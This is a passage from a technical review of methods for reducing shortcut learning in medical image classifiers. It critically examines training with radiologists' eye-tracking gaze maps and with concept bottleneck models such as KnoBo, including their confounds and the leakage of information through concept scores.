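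Maps are weakest as evidence of what a network relies on when training rewarded the maps. In the COVID-19 comparison, the network trained on Grad-CAM maps learned to produce maps that did not show its use of the background, and it did worse at new hospitals than a network with plain training. Faruqui and Dubey, who used Grad-CAM both to train and to evaluate their networks, acknowledge that better alignment with the marked regions does not prove that the networks rely on them. The same caution applies when physicians repeatedly correct a model's maps. Editing the image, as DeGrave and colleagues did, gives better evidence.

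## Training with recordings of where radiologists look

Radiologists look at the parts of an X-ray that interest them, so an eye tracker can record those parts during an ordinary reading, and nobody has to outline them. Developers have used these recordings, as they have used drawn outlines, to try to keep networks from relying on shortcuts. The recordings are noisier than outlines, and few experiments have tested whether networks trained with them do better at a new hospital.

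### From eye movements to a map

An eye tracker films the eyes and calculates where on the screen they are pointed. Software divides the recording into fixations, in which the gaze rests on one spot for a fraction of a second, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. Developers usually keep only the fixations, of which one reading of a chest X-ray typically contains about a hundred.

Fixations are scattered points, but most methods need a value for every pixel. The usual solution places a smooth hill on each fixation and adds up the hills:

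M(x, y) = Σᵢ tᵢ · exp( −[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)²] / 2σ² )

Here (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the position of fixation i, tᵢ is its duration and σ sets the width of the hill. *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes* (Lee, Jing and colleagues, 2026) sets σ to the number of pixels in one degree of the reader's view, roughly the area that the eye sees most sharply.

*GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) represented each fixation as a cone instead of a hill. A fixation of t milliseconds with a pupil d millimetres wide preserves a circle with a radius of 50 + t·d/10 pixels, and its effect fades evenly towards the edge. With a 4 mm pupil, a fixation of 240 milliseconds gives a radius of 146 pixels. The program limits every duration to between 150 and 300 milliseconds and caps the sum of overlapping cones at 1. The finished map therefore reflects where a person looked much more than how long they looked there.

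### Ways to use the map

The simplest use of a gaze map is as a mask. GazeRIB multiplies each training image by its map, which blacks out the areas nobody viewed. *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) applies a mask inside a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. Its model, EG-ViT, keeps the 49 most-viewed of 196 patches and brings the others back just before the last layer to retain some context.

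The loss function can also use the gaze map, penalising the network when its attention map differs from the radiologist's, as with drawn regions. This method needs the gaze map only during training, so the clinic doesn't need an eye tracker.

A third use of gaze recordings is as an extra input to the model. *GazeGNN* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph neural network, which treats image patches as points and links those that resemble each other. It describes each patch by adding up numbers for its appearance, its position and the total time the radiologist looked at it. GazeGNN needed 0.35 seconds per image, while an older two-input method needed 9 seconds, mostly to build a smooth gaze map that GazeGNN does without. But a radiologist with an eye tracker has to read every new image before the model can. A radiologist who suspects pneumonia will probably look at the suspicious area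 for longer, so the model also receives a hint of the radiologist's opinion and is a less independent check on it. *Gaze-directed Vision GNN for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Medical Image* (2024) describes training a second network to predict the gaze map from the image, so that no tracker is needed in the clinic.

Finally, a model can train on gaze data before it learns its main task. Lee, Jing and colleagues trained GazeX, a model with two billion weights that handles both images and text, on 2,442 recordings of radiologists' gaze as they dictated their findings. The model learned to predict where the radiologists looked for each finding and in what order, and to restore the order of shuffled sequences. It then learned to write reports and answer questions about X-rays.

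### The GazeRIB experiment

GazeRIB is the most thorough test of gaze masks so far. Five radiologists and three residents (physicians still training in radiology) had each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times over about three months. Each of their 5,685 usable recordings produced one masked image. The task was to grade lung disease from normal to severe in patients imaged for COVID-19.

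Kittisut and colleagues took seven network designs already trained on everyday photographs and trained all their layers on the masked images. They then froze these layers and trained a new head, the small final part that turns the network's internal values into grades, on the 80 original X-rays. The finished models therefore work on whole images. The team trained 910 models, one for each combination of network design, ten random seeds and 13 training conditions (eight single readers, four panels and a baseline without gaze). They tested the models on a separate set of 2,897 X-rays from 1,366 patients at the same health system, Emory in Atlanta, after setting aside a fifth for validation.

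They also tested the models, without retraining, on two outside collections, SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA (6,334 X-rays from Spanish and international sources) and MIMIC-Eye (1,938 X-rays from a hospital in Boston). For these collections, the models only had to separate normal from abnormal images. Macro F1 in the table is the average of the F1 scores for the four grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one.

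| Gaze used in training | Masked images | Macro F1, Emory | AUC, Emory | AUC, SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA | AUC, MIMIC-Eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.2% | 0.647 | 0.688 | 0.674 |
| One reader (average of eight) | 680–720 | 33.0% | 0.663 | 0.688 | 0.660 |
| Three residents | 2,120 | 37.0% | 0.694 | 0.707 | 0.670 |
| Five radiologists | 3,565 | 36.5% | 0.690 | 0.708 | 0.665 |
| Four radiologists, one resident | 3,541 | 36.5% | 0.688 | 0.712 | 0.669 |
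| All eight | 5,685 | 38.6% | 0.706 | 0.730 | 0.682 |

Every panel raised macro F1 significantly, by 5.3 to 7.5 percentage points. No single reader did, although two of the eight significantly raised AUC. On SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA, all four panels raised AUC, by 0.019 to 0.042. On MIMIC-Eye, no panel differed significantly from the baseline, and the single-reader models were 0.014 worse than the baseline on average (p = 0.008). The p-values for these two outside datasets are not corrected for multiple comparisons.

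The averages combine network designs with very different results. With gaze from all eight readers, macro F1 rose by 10 to 15 points for four convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and by 8 points for a fifth. The vision transformer's macro F1 fell from 24.5% to 17.1%. Swin, another transformer, stayed at 38% on average, but the standard deviation between its runs rose from 6 to 19 points, so some runs probably failed almost completely. On SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA, Swin without gaze had an AUC of 0.768, higher than the eight-reader average of 0.730, so adding gaze to Swin would have reduced its accuracy there.

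### What produced the gain?

The baseline and the gaze models differed in more than gaze. Kittisut and colleagues trained only the head of the baseline, but for the gaze models they first retrained the whole network on X-rays. Layers adapted to X-rays may well work better than layers trained only on everyday photographs, whatever the masks show. The researchers acknowledge this and defend the baseline by arguing that retraining a whole network on 80 images risks overfitting, but they did not measure how such a network performs.

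The single-reader models also had all their layers retrained but gained only 1.9 points, so retraining on some 700 masked images doesn't account for the panels' larger gains. However, the panels also had three to eight times as many masked images. Kittisut and colleagues point out that the five radiologists supplied 68% more images than the three residents, yet training on their images produced a slightly smaller gain. This suggests that the benefit doesn't grow steadily with the number of images, but it could still grow up to about 2,000 images and then level off.

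Panels also revealed more of each X-ray. The mask from one unassisted reading kept 20.6% of the image on average, while the combined masks of three readers kept 34.0% and those of eight kept 45.1%. A single reader's masks may hide too much, and a panel may help by restoring some of it. Several thousand varied cut-outs of the same 80 X-rays could also act as ordinary augmentation, even if their positions were unrelated to gaze. Training with random masks of the same size, or with masks swapped between patients, would test this. Kittisut and colleagues report neither test, so their results support the procedure as a whole but don't show that it works because of gaze.

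Each low p-value comes from 70 pairs of models trained on the same 80 X-rays, so it shows that the gain was consistent across designs and seeds, but not that another 80 X-rays would produce it. The gains elsewhere were also smaller than the 0.059 rise in AUC at Emory. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it gives no sign that gaze data reduced the loss of accuracy at a new hospital beyond making the models somewhat better in general.

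The models are also not close to clinical use. When classifying images as normal or abnormal, panels roughly halved the calibration error, from 0.142 to between 0.069 and 0.080. However, their Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was between 0.085 and 0.087, at best slightly better than the 0.087 obtained by giving every patient the same probability.

### A test with random attention

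Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Following the Diagnostic Trace*, ran the kind of control that GazeRIB lacks. Their model, VCC-Net, has a generator that predicts a radiologist's attention map and a classifier that uses the map to decide which image patches to link. Its loss includes an alignment term:

L_align = average over all pairs of patches of ( D_f − D_a )²

For each pair, D_f is the difference between the patches' internal values and D_a is the difference in the attention they received, both rescaled from 0 to 1. The term pushes the network to give similar values to patches that received similar attention. This may not always be desirable, since a radiologist can look equally long at a nodule and at a healthy heart border.

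Wu and colleagues used eye-tracking data for collapsed lung. For tuberculosis, they recorded ordinary computer mouse movements and kept the places where the pointer lingered. The table gives accuracy with different attention maps.

| Attention map | Collapsed lung | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| None (classifier alone) | 83.2% | 88.4% |
| Random | 82.4% | 90.9% |
| Radiologist's | 86.0% | 91.3% |
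| Generated | 88.4% | 92.4% |
| Generated and radiologist's combined | 88.8% | 92.6% |

For collapsed lung, real gaze did better than random attention by 3.6 points. All the accuracies in that column are multiples of 0.4%, which fits a test set of 250 images, so the difference is probably nine images. For tuberculosis, the radiologist's traces added 2.9 points to the classifier alone, and random attention added 2.5. That difference is only about ten of 2,200 images, so most of the gain apparently came from other parts of the method. A similar result for GazeRIB's masks would not be surprising.

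Generated maps did better than real ones on both tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to radiologists sometimes looking at healthy structures. But the generator also learned from the diagnosis labels, so its maps may partly contain the network's own guess at the diagnosis. VCC-Net's test images came from the same collections as its training images, so the results measure its accuracy only on images from those collections.

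### Gaze against shortcuts

Ma and colleagues designed EG-ViT to prevent shortcuts. On mammograms, it raised the accuracy of a small vision transformer from 83.1% to 92.8%. Masks of the same size based on the network's own attribution map left accuracy at 83.1%, which suggests that the radiologist's gaze supplied useful information. The arrangement of the mask also mattered. A single block of 49 patches around the most-viewed point lowered accuracy to 79.5%. But ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, reached 91.6% without gaze and had a slightly higher AUC than EG-ViT. The gain therefore came largely from bringing a weak starting model up to the level of a common one.

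The evidence on shortcuts is weaker. Ma and colleagues compared attribution maps by eye and judged EG-ViT's better on 264 of 410 mammograms, often because the plain transformer had highlighted the background. They did not test whether EG-ViT stayed accurate when the background changed. They may also have created part of the problem by cropping mammograms with a mass around the mass and normal ones at random, because the amount of background in a crop could then have helped the network recognise a normal case.

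Wang and colleagues tested robustness by adding random noise to the test images. GazeGNN lost 2.8% in accuracy, while a network trained with an attention penalty lost 13.8%. However, GazeGNN still received the gaze of a radiologist who had read the clean image, so the noise left part of its input intact. Robustness to noise is also weak evidence that a network would work well at a new hospital. On clean images, removing gaze lowered accuracy from 83.2% to 80.4%. Such a small difference is hard to trust because the researchers had chosen which version of the network to keep by its accuracy on the test images.

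On an outside set of X-rays from Indiana, GazeX identified findings in its reports more accurately than the other report-writing models in the comparison, without further training on those X-rays. Those models differ from GazeX in many ways besides gaze, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gaze. Lee, Jing and colleagues found that removing parts of the gaze training one at a time lowered performance, but they tested this only on images from the collection used for training.

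Training with gaze may preserve some shortcuts, but none of these experiments included a planted-confound test. Radiologists routinely check tubes and other devices, so a map of their gaze will often include the chest drain that networks use as a sign of collapsed lung. EG-ViT and VCC-Net were both trained to recognise collapsed lung, but neither study reports accuracy separately for patients without a drain. Scanner texture inside the viewed area also remains, as it does with drawn regions.

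### What a fixation means

A fixation shows where a radiologist looked, but not why. *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis* (Pham, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a radiologist might search: following a mental checklist, responding to whatever stands out, or scanning the whole image briefly before concentrating on one abnormality. A radiologist can use the same fixation to check for several findings, and many fixations only confirm that an area is healthy.

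Lee, Go and colleagues (2026), in *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography*, tested whether the highest point of a gaze map fell inside the area that radiologists had marked for a finding. They used 987 findings that radiologists had both dictated and marked with ellipses.

| Map | Highest point inside the marked area |
|---|---|
| All fixations, weighted by duration | 40.6% |
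| Usual location of the finding in other patients, without gaze | 50.4% |
| Fixations from 1.5 seconds before the radiologist mentioned the finding to the end of the sentence | 62.1% |
| Timing, usual location and words such as "left" combined | 79.2% |
| Fixations weighted by a small trained network | 82.5% |

A map of the whole reading was thus a worse guide to a finding than the finding's usual location, which requires no eye tracker. The recordings still contain information about the individual patient. When the researchers replaced each recording with those of other patients who had the same finding, described as being in the same position, the share of correct peaks fell by 28 percentage points. A developer who wants to use gaze instead of drawn regions should therefore also record the dictation and match each finding to its own fixations. Lee, Go and colleagues evaluated only the maps,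 so it is still unknown how much better a classifier trained on the improved maps would be.

Gaze maps also leave out peripheral vision. A radiologist can notice an enlarged heart or a difference between the two lungs without looking directly at every part of them. Ma and colleagues cite research showing that experts take in a larger area at a glance than novices do, so the most skilled readers' maps may be the least complete. To account for peripheral vision, Pham and colleagues' model of gaze combines fine detail at each fixation with a coarse view of the whole image. Hard masks discard that wider view, which is a good reason for GazeRIB's final training step on whole X-rays. And if a radiologist misses a nodule, the map may black it out even though a label from another source marks the patient as ill.

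### How many readers, and at what cost?

How similar two radiologists' gaze appears depends on how it is measured. In GazeRIB, two readers' masks overlapped on average in 41% of the area they covered together. Lee, Jing and colleagues compared five radiologists on 41 X-rays and found correlations between their eye paths of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically. When they reduced each reading to a few smooth blobs, the average similarity exceeded 0.9. Most of that agreement could arise because everyone looks at the lungs and heart.

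GazeRIB provides the only direct evidence on how many readers a developer needs. Training with gaze from its three residents achieved 73% to 80% of the gain from using all eight readers, depending on the measure, but the experiment tested only one of the 56 possible panels of three. Choosing a single good reader looks unwise, because the radiologist whose gaze helped most at Emory, raising macro F1 by 3.8 points, was the one whose gaze led to the lowest AUC on both outside collections.

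Recording conditions also affect where radiologists look. In four of the nine sessions, GazeRIB's readers saw the output of an earlier AI model beside the X-ray. A mask from one of these sessions kept 10.3% of the image, half as much as a mask from an unassisted reading. A hospital that already uses such software would therefore record different gaze data, and a network trained on that data could learn to miss some of the same findings as the older model.

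Recording gaze during routine work adds little time per image, but it requires equipment and calibration, and some sessions fail, so gaze collections are small. REFLACX, the source of GazeX's recordings, covers 2,616 of the 377,110 X-rays in the collection it draws on. Mouse traces need no special equipment, but Wu and colleagues' traces came from one radiologist and barely did better than random attention.

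Repeated readings for research take far more time. If each took one minute, GazeRIB's planned 5,760 readings would require 96 hours of experts' time for 80 X-rays. At half a minute per box, one radiologist could mark the same X-rays in 40 minutes. Kittisut and colleagues did not compare their masks with drawn boxes, so there is no evidence yet that the extra hours produce a better model.

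## Making the model decide through findings that physicians name

Drawn regions and gaze recordings can train a network to use the relevant part of an image, but scanner texture inside the lung can still influence the diagnosis. Physicians can also name the findings they look for. A concept bottleneck model scores each finding on such a list, then computes the diagnosis from those scores alone. The findings are called "concepts", and the short list of scores is the "bottleneck" because all information about the image has to pass through it.

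### Two functions

The model consists of two functions, one inside the other:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The function g turns the image x into one score per finding, and f turns those scores into the diagnosis ŷ. g is usually a deep network, and f can be as simple as a weighted sum. Suppose a model for heart failure uses three findings and a constant of −2.

| Finding | Score from the image | Weight | Product |
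|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.3 | +2 | 0.6 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.9 | +3 | 2.7 |
| Clear lungs | 0.4 | −2 | −0.8 |

The products and the constant add up to 0.5, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 62%. A physician looks at the X-ray, sees that the supposed fluid is a fold of skin and sets that score to 0. The sum drops to −2.2 and the probability to 10%. In an ordinary network, no single number represents the fluid, so she could only accept or reject the whole diagnosis.

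This design alone doesn't prevent shortcuts. The function f can't use a metal token on the film directly, because the token isn't on the list of findings, but g can still use the token to score those findings.

### Training on knee X-rays

Researchers had built models of this kind for recognising faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary deep networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea with a recipe that works for any network. The developer resizes one layer so that it has one value per finding and adds a loss that pulls each value towards the finding's label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

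- Independent: g learns to score the findings, and f separately learns the diagnosis from the true findings.
- Sequential: g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores.
- Joint: both learn together, with the loss L_diagnosis + λ · Σⱼ L_finding j.

In joint training, λ sets how closely the scores have to match the true findings. If λ is small, the scores can stop matching the findings they are named after whenever that improves the diagnosis.

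The main test used 36,369 knee X-rays. Radiologists had graded the arthritis on a four-level scale and assessed ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 grades for sequential and joint training, 0.435 for independent training and 0.441 for an ordinary network. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on this task, and the sequential model needed about a quarter of the images to match the ordinary network. However, an ordinary network that also learned to predict the findings, without basing its diagnosis on them, reached 0.425. Most of the small gain may have come from the extra labels rather than the bottleneck.

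Correcting findings had a larger effect. When Koh and colleagues replaced the model's scores for two findings with the radiologists' values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the lowest error once all ten values were correct, because its f had learned from true findings. In a joint model with λ at 0.01, correcting the findings made the diagnosis slightly worse, which means that its scores no longer represented the findings they were named after.

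These corrections were made on knee images from the same collection as the training images. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that corrections on medical images from new sources often require specialist knowledge and don't consistently improve the diagnosis. A hospital that relies on its physicians to correct the model's errors should test whether their corrections improve the diagnosis on its own images.

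Koh and colleagues also added a shortcut to the training data, though only in photographs of birds. In training, each of 200 species appeared against its own type of background, and at test time the backgrounds changed. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Many species share a finding such as a black wing, so black wings appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the model was less likely to associate them with any one background.

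Most medical tasks lack this protection because they have only a few diagnoses. If every patient with pneumonia comes from one hospital, nearly every lung with signs of pneumonia comes from there too, so g can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the signs. Koh and colleagues warn that an arbitrary list of findings won't make a model more robust. The finding labels should therefore come from images in which the shortcut and the disease are not correlated.

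### Getting the list and the labels

Few hospitals have ten expert assessments for every image, but most have written reports. In *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2024) asked a radiologist to read 100 reports and highlight the phrases that would matter for a diagnosis. This gave 28 findings. Software then searched the reports of 2,374 X-rays for these findings, ignoring negative mentions such as "no nodule".

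The first model's top-scoring finding was correct only 27.3% of the time, partly because the list of 28 findings contained near-duplicates such as "nodular opacity" and "nodular opacities". The radiologist then merged the findings into six groups, such as mass, nodule and irregular hilum (the hilum is the area where vessels and airways enter the lung). After this change, the top-scoring group was correct 97.1% of the time, and F1 for cancer rose from 0.76 to 0.94 with the same type of f. An ordinary network had an F1 of 0.78.

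Merging duplicates is sensible, but these figures probably overstate the benefit because choosing among six groups is easier than choosing among 28 findings. One of the original findings was "lung cancer", and one of the six groups was "unremarkable", meaning a healthy scan. The diagnosis labels also came from software that had read the same reports. If a finding merely restates the diagnosis, the physician has nothing to check, and g has to make the whole diagnosis and can use shortcuts as easily as an ordinary network. A developer should ask for findings that are visible on a single image, clearly different from each other and not just another name for the disease.

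### How KnoBo works

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) automated these steps in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* and tested the resulting model against planted shortcuts. The model, KnoBo (short for "knowledge-enhanced bottlenecks"), takes its list of findings from medical texts.

To build the list, the procedure first searches 5.5 million articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, for passages about the diagnoses. The language model GPT-4 turns the ten best matches into yes/no questions, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" (a hazy area in the lung). It is instructed not to name the disease in its questions. The procedure then uses each new question to search for more passages. GPT-4 also checks that each finding differs from the others, is visible in the image and occurs often enough to learn from. The procedure aims for 200 findings and keeps the 150 that the program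 can recognise most accurately.

The labels for X-rays come from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of X-rays with radiologists' reports. For each finding, the program selects the 1,000 reports whose wording is most similar to the finding and 1,000 others at random. Flan-T5, a smaller language model, then classifies each report by whether it implies that the finding is present. Skin photographs have no such reports, so GPT-4V, a model that can process images, generated descriptions of 56,590 photographs.

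Next, the program trains a separate classifier for each finding. A vision transformer already trained on the images and their texts converts each image into a vector, and the classifier computes the probability of the finding from a weighted sum of the vector's entries. The transformer's weights stay fixed. Because the finding labels come from a separate collection, a hospital or patient group that predicts the diagnosis in the later training images does not necessarily predict the findings in this collection.

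Finally, KnoBo learns how much each finding counts for or against each diagnosis. GPT-4 can supply the expected direction for every pair, +1 if the finding supports the diagnosis and −1 if it speaks against it. The loss penalises weights that disagree:

loss = classification loss + (1 / NC) · Σ | tanh(w) − s |

N is the number of diagnoses, C the number of findings, w the weight for one pair and s its expected sign. The function tanh squeezes each weight to between −1 and 1. If s is +1, a weight of 2 adds 0.04 to the sum, a weight of 0 adds 1 and a weight of −2 adds 1.96. The penalty therefore also pushes weights that already have the expected sign further from zero. Since s is never 0, the penalty pushes the model to use every finding for every diagnosis, including findings irrelevant to that diagnosis.

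### Results with the shortcut reversed

Yang and colleagues ran ten tests with deliberately confounded training data, each involving two diagnoses. In training, every image with one diagnosis came from one group, such as men, and every image with the other diagnosis came from the opposite group, so reweighting could not have helped. The table shows accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. The third column shows results for a transformer that learned from the same finding labels but has no bottleneck.

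| Planted factor | Fine-tuned transformer, reversed | Finding labels without bottleneck, reversed | KnoBo, reversed | KnoBo, as in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X-rays:** sex | 30.9% | 74.3% | 78.6% | 88.6% |
| Age | 3.2% | 53.8% | 38.8% | 88.8% |
| Patient's position | 2.7% | 39.0% | 45.3% | 95.7% |
| Race | 48.2% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 84.0% |
| Source collection | 0.1% | 31.8% | 52.3% | 91.6% |
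| *Average* | 17.0% | 55.1% | 58.8% | 89.7% |
| **Skin:** sex | 69.0% | 78.3% | 79.7% | 84.0% |
| Age | 61.3% | 66.0% | 67.7% | 88.0% |
| Body site | 38.3% | 50.2% | 58.8% | 80.7% |
| Skin colour | 59.2% | 73.1% | 75.8% | 89.2% |
| Hospital | 10.0% | 27.9% | 77.5% | 88.2% |
| *Average* | 47.6% | 59.1% | 70.5% | 86.0% |

Yang and colleagues report these averages, although KnoBo's five reversed skin results actually average 71.9%. KnoBo's advantage over the fine-tuned transformer is very large. The researchers kept the version of each model with the highest accuracy on validation images in which the shortcut still held, without using reversed images to choose. A developer with only biased data would have to choose the same way.

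But the X-ray average includes two tests on which KnoBo did worse than a coin toss, scoring 38.8% on age and 45.3% on position. A model that ignored the planted factor would score about the same before and after the reversal. KnoBo lost 50 points on each of these tests, so it was still using age and position heavily. On the source test, which is closest to the problem of a new hospital, it scored 52.3%, barely better than guessing. The skin results are uneven too, with more than half of the total gain coming from the hospital test.

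A likely reason is that age and position change the findings themselves. The heart looks larger on an X-ray of a patient lying down, and the aorta often widens with age. A correct score for "enlarged heart" therefore partly reveals the patient's position, and f learns its weights from training data in which position determines the diagnosis. The sign penalty limits this shortcut only when it would require a weight with the wrong sign.

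KnoBo was also less accurate than the fine-tuned transformer when the shortcut stayed as it was in training, scoring 89.7% against 96.7% on X-rays and 86.0% against 95.6% on skin photographs. Some of that difference comes from cases the transformer got right through the shortcut, so ten ordinary datasets without a planted shortcut give a fairer comparison. On X-rays, KnoBo averaged 73.1% and the transformer 70.2%, but on COVID-19 X-rays KnoBo scored 88.0% and the transformer 96.5%. On skin photographs, KnoBo averaged 78.1% and the transformer 84.3%. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower skin accuracy to the descriptions, which a language model wrote instead of physicians. A dermatology clinic whose images resemble the training data would get about six fewer correct diagnoses in every hundred with KnoBo than with the transformer.

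### Which part did the work?

KnoBo differs from the fine-tuned transformer in several ways, and Yang and colleagues' other experiments help separate the effects of these differences. In the table, "reversed" is the average over the five tests with a planted confound, and "ordinary" is the average over the five datasets without a planted confound.

| Model | X-rays, reversed | X-rays, ordinary | Skin, reversed | Skin, ordinary |
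|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned transformer | 17.0% | 70.2% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| Same transformer, only the last layer trained | 30.7% | 73.8% | 52.1% | 82.8% |
| Finding labels without bottleneck | 55.1% | 67.0% | 59.1% | 77.2% |
| KnoBo without trained finding classifiers | 51.5% | 70.1% | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| KnoBo without the sign penalty | 48.1% | 73.6% | 69.1% | 78.4% |
| KnoBo | 58.8% | 73.1% | 70.5% | 78.1% |
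| KnoBo's findings plus a route around them | 30.6% | 74.7% | 52.0% | 81.7% |

Training fewer weights helped even without the findings. Accuracy on reversed X-rays rose from 17.0% to 30.7% when the transformer was fixed and only a new last layer was trained. A fair estimate of the findings' contribution should therefore start from 30.7%.

On X-rays, the finding labels accounted for most of the remaining improvement. The transformer trained on them without a bottleneck reached 55.1%, more than KnoBo without its sign penalty. The penalty added 10.7 points to KnoBo and barely lowered its accuracy on ordinary X-rays. Accuracy on ordinary X-rays was also about six points higher with a bottleneck than with the finding labels alone. On skin photographs, the sign penalty added only 1.4 points. The bottleneck mattered more there, since KnoBo without the penalty scored 10 points higher on reversed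 images than the model with finding labels alone.

The medical texts contributed little to accuracy. Yang and colleagues averaged planted and ordinary tests into one overall score. For X-rays, this score was 73.7% with findings from PubMed, 72.4% with findings from textbooks, and 72.9% when GPT-4 listed findings without any texts. For skin photographs, it was 78.2% with PubMed and 77.7% with GPT-4 alone. The texts are useful mainly because each finding comes with the passage that supports it, so a physician can check its source.

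Physicians had little direct part in building KnoBo. Radiologists contributed indirectly through the X-ray reports they had written, but language models chose the findings and labelled them. Two medical students rated a sample of 30 findings from each list. On a scale of 1 to 4, the X-ray findings from PubMed averaged 3.70 for relevance but only 2.77 for whether an image could confirm them. Some of the rejected findings concerned changes over time, which a single image can't show, and one concerned whether a skin lesion was larger than 6 mm.

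A hospital could probably do better by having its own physicians review the list, since 150 short questions take an hour or two. Labelling takes longer, but 100 reports per finding work nearly as well as 2,000. KnoBo's overall score on X-rays fell from 73.7% to 72.1% with the smaller number. Labelling 100 reports for each of 150 findings requires 15,000 yes/no answers, or about 21 hours at five seconds each.

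### Ranking findings by importance

A physician can also say how much each finding matters for a diagnosis. Pathologists recognise an eosinophil, a type of white blood cell, mainly by its red granules, and its shape hardly matters. *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pang, Ke and colleagues, MICCAI 2024) presents a method for training a model to weight findings as physicians do.

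They asked a pathologist to rank 11 findings as high, middle or low in importance on 50 images, ten for each of five cell types, and averaged her rankings for each type. During training, the program removes one finding at a time by setting its scores to zero and measures how far the probability of each cell type moves:

Δₖₗ = | ŷₖ − ŷₖ without finding l |

Here k is the cell type and l the finding. The loss then rewards large changes for important findings and small changes for unimportant ones:

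loss = φ · L_findings + L_diagnosis + λ · ( Σ_high |1 − Δₖₗ| + Σ_low |Δₖₗ| )

The factors φ and λ set the strength of the terms. If removing the granule colour lowers the probability of an eosinophil from 90% to 50%, Δ is 0.4. The term for that finding is then 0.6 if the finding ranks high and 0.4 if it ranks low. Findings in the middle rank add nothing.

Pang and colleagues tested six network designs on two outside collections of blood cells, with different stains and microscopes, and one outside collection of skin photographs. For the skin task, they took the ranking from a published discussion instead of asking a physician. Average F1 was higher with the ranking in all 18 comparisons, by 1.2 to 8.1 percentage points, although most of the confidence intervals overlapped. The method recovered only a small part of the performance the models lost on outside collections. Every design scored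 above 99% on familiar blood cells, but on the harder outside collection they scored 40% to 54% without the ranking and 47% to 58% with it.

They also ran a control with random rankings, similar to the random attention maps in Wu and colleagues' gaze study. With one design, F1 on the two outside collections was 66.3% and 54.5% without a ranking, 67.4% and 52.7% with a random one, and 70.5% and 58.4% with the pathologist's. This is reasonable evidence that the pathologist's knowledge helped, and not just the removal of findings during training. But the control covers only one design, and on the second collection the intervals for the random and real rankings overlap.

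The method could also make the model very sensitive to errors in a single important finding, because the loss is lowest when removing that finding completely changes the answer. Granule colour, for example, depends on the stain, so a different laboratory's stain could cause such errors.

The conference's published reviews were divided. One reviewer recommended rejection because the study compared the method only with a plain concept bottleneck model, and asked how the method would handle chest X-rays, which can have more than 50 findings, or an incomplete list of findings. Another supported the paper but objected that physicians have to rank every finding for every diagnosis. With 50 findings and 14 diagnoses, that would be 700 rankings. This reviewer also asked why the researchers did not simply constrain the weights.

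Pang and colleagues replied that removing findings works for any f, while constraints on weights often work well only when f is a weighted sum. That is fair, but KnoBo's f is a weighted sum, and its simpler sign penalty worked well on X-rays. Pang and colleagues also argued that their extra loss could be added to newer bottleneck models, but the conference's rules did not allow new experiments in the reply. They did not answer the question about incomplete lists.

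### Leakage

A finding score can contain information unrelated to the finding, which researchers call leakage. Suppose g scores "enlarged heart" at 0.9 for every patient with an enlarged heart at hospital A and at 0.7 for those at hospital B. With a cut-off of 0.5, g identifies the finding correctly in all these patients. But if f multiplies the score by 20 and subtracts 16, the result is 2 for A and −2 for B, which gives disease probabilities of 88% and 12%. The diagnosis for these patients then depends on their hospital, even though they all have the same finding.

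*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) therefore classes leakage as a kind of shortcut learning. Leakage also undermines physicians' corrections. If a physician changes the 0.7 to 1 because the heart is clearly enlarged, the probability jumps to 98%, even though she has only confirmed what the model had already found.

Joint training encourages leakage because the loss for the diagnosis also changes the finding scores. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which used the same knee X-rays as Koh and colleagues, acknowledges that results depend heavily on λ. In independent training, f learns from true yes/no findings, so it can't learn to use small differences between scores. Independent training raised the error on the knee X-rays only from 0.418 to 0.435, but it raised the share of misclassified bird photographs from 19.9% to 24.0%.

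Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.7 and 0.9. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* notes that leakage is weaker with yes/no scores but still occurs. For example, g might score fluid around the lungs as present too often at one hospital, and those errors would help f recognise the hospital. KnoBo trains its finding classifiers before f and without the diagnosis labels, so training does not reward them for encoding extra information in the scores. But its 150 scores are still probabilities with many decimal places, and they come from a transformer that may encode the hospital. Leakage could therefore explain part of KnoBo's large drop on reversed X-rays, along with the real effects of age and position on the findings.

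High accuracy on the findings doesn't rule out leakage, so a developer has to test for it separately. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a measure that starts with the findings least related to the diagnosis and adds the others one by one. At each step, it compares how well the model's scores and the true findings predict the diagnosis. The measure is 0 if the scores never do better than the true findings, and a value close to 1 means heavy leakage. The test requires true findings for a set of images, and providing them is a well-defined task of limited size for physicians. Physicians could also help with a simpler check for hospital shortcuts. Among patients with the same true findings, the scores should not predict which hospital an image came from.

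### Incomplete lists

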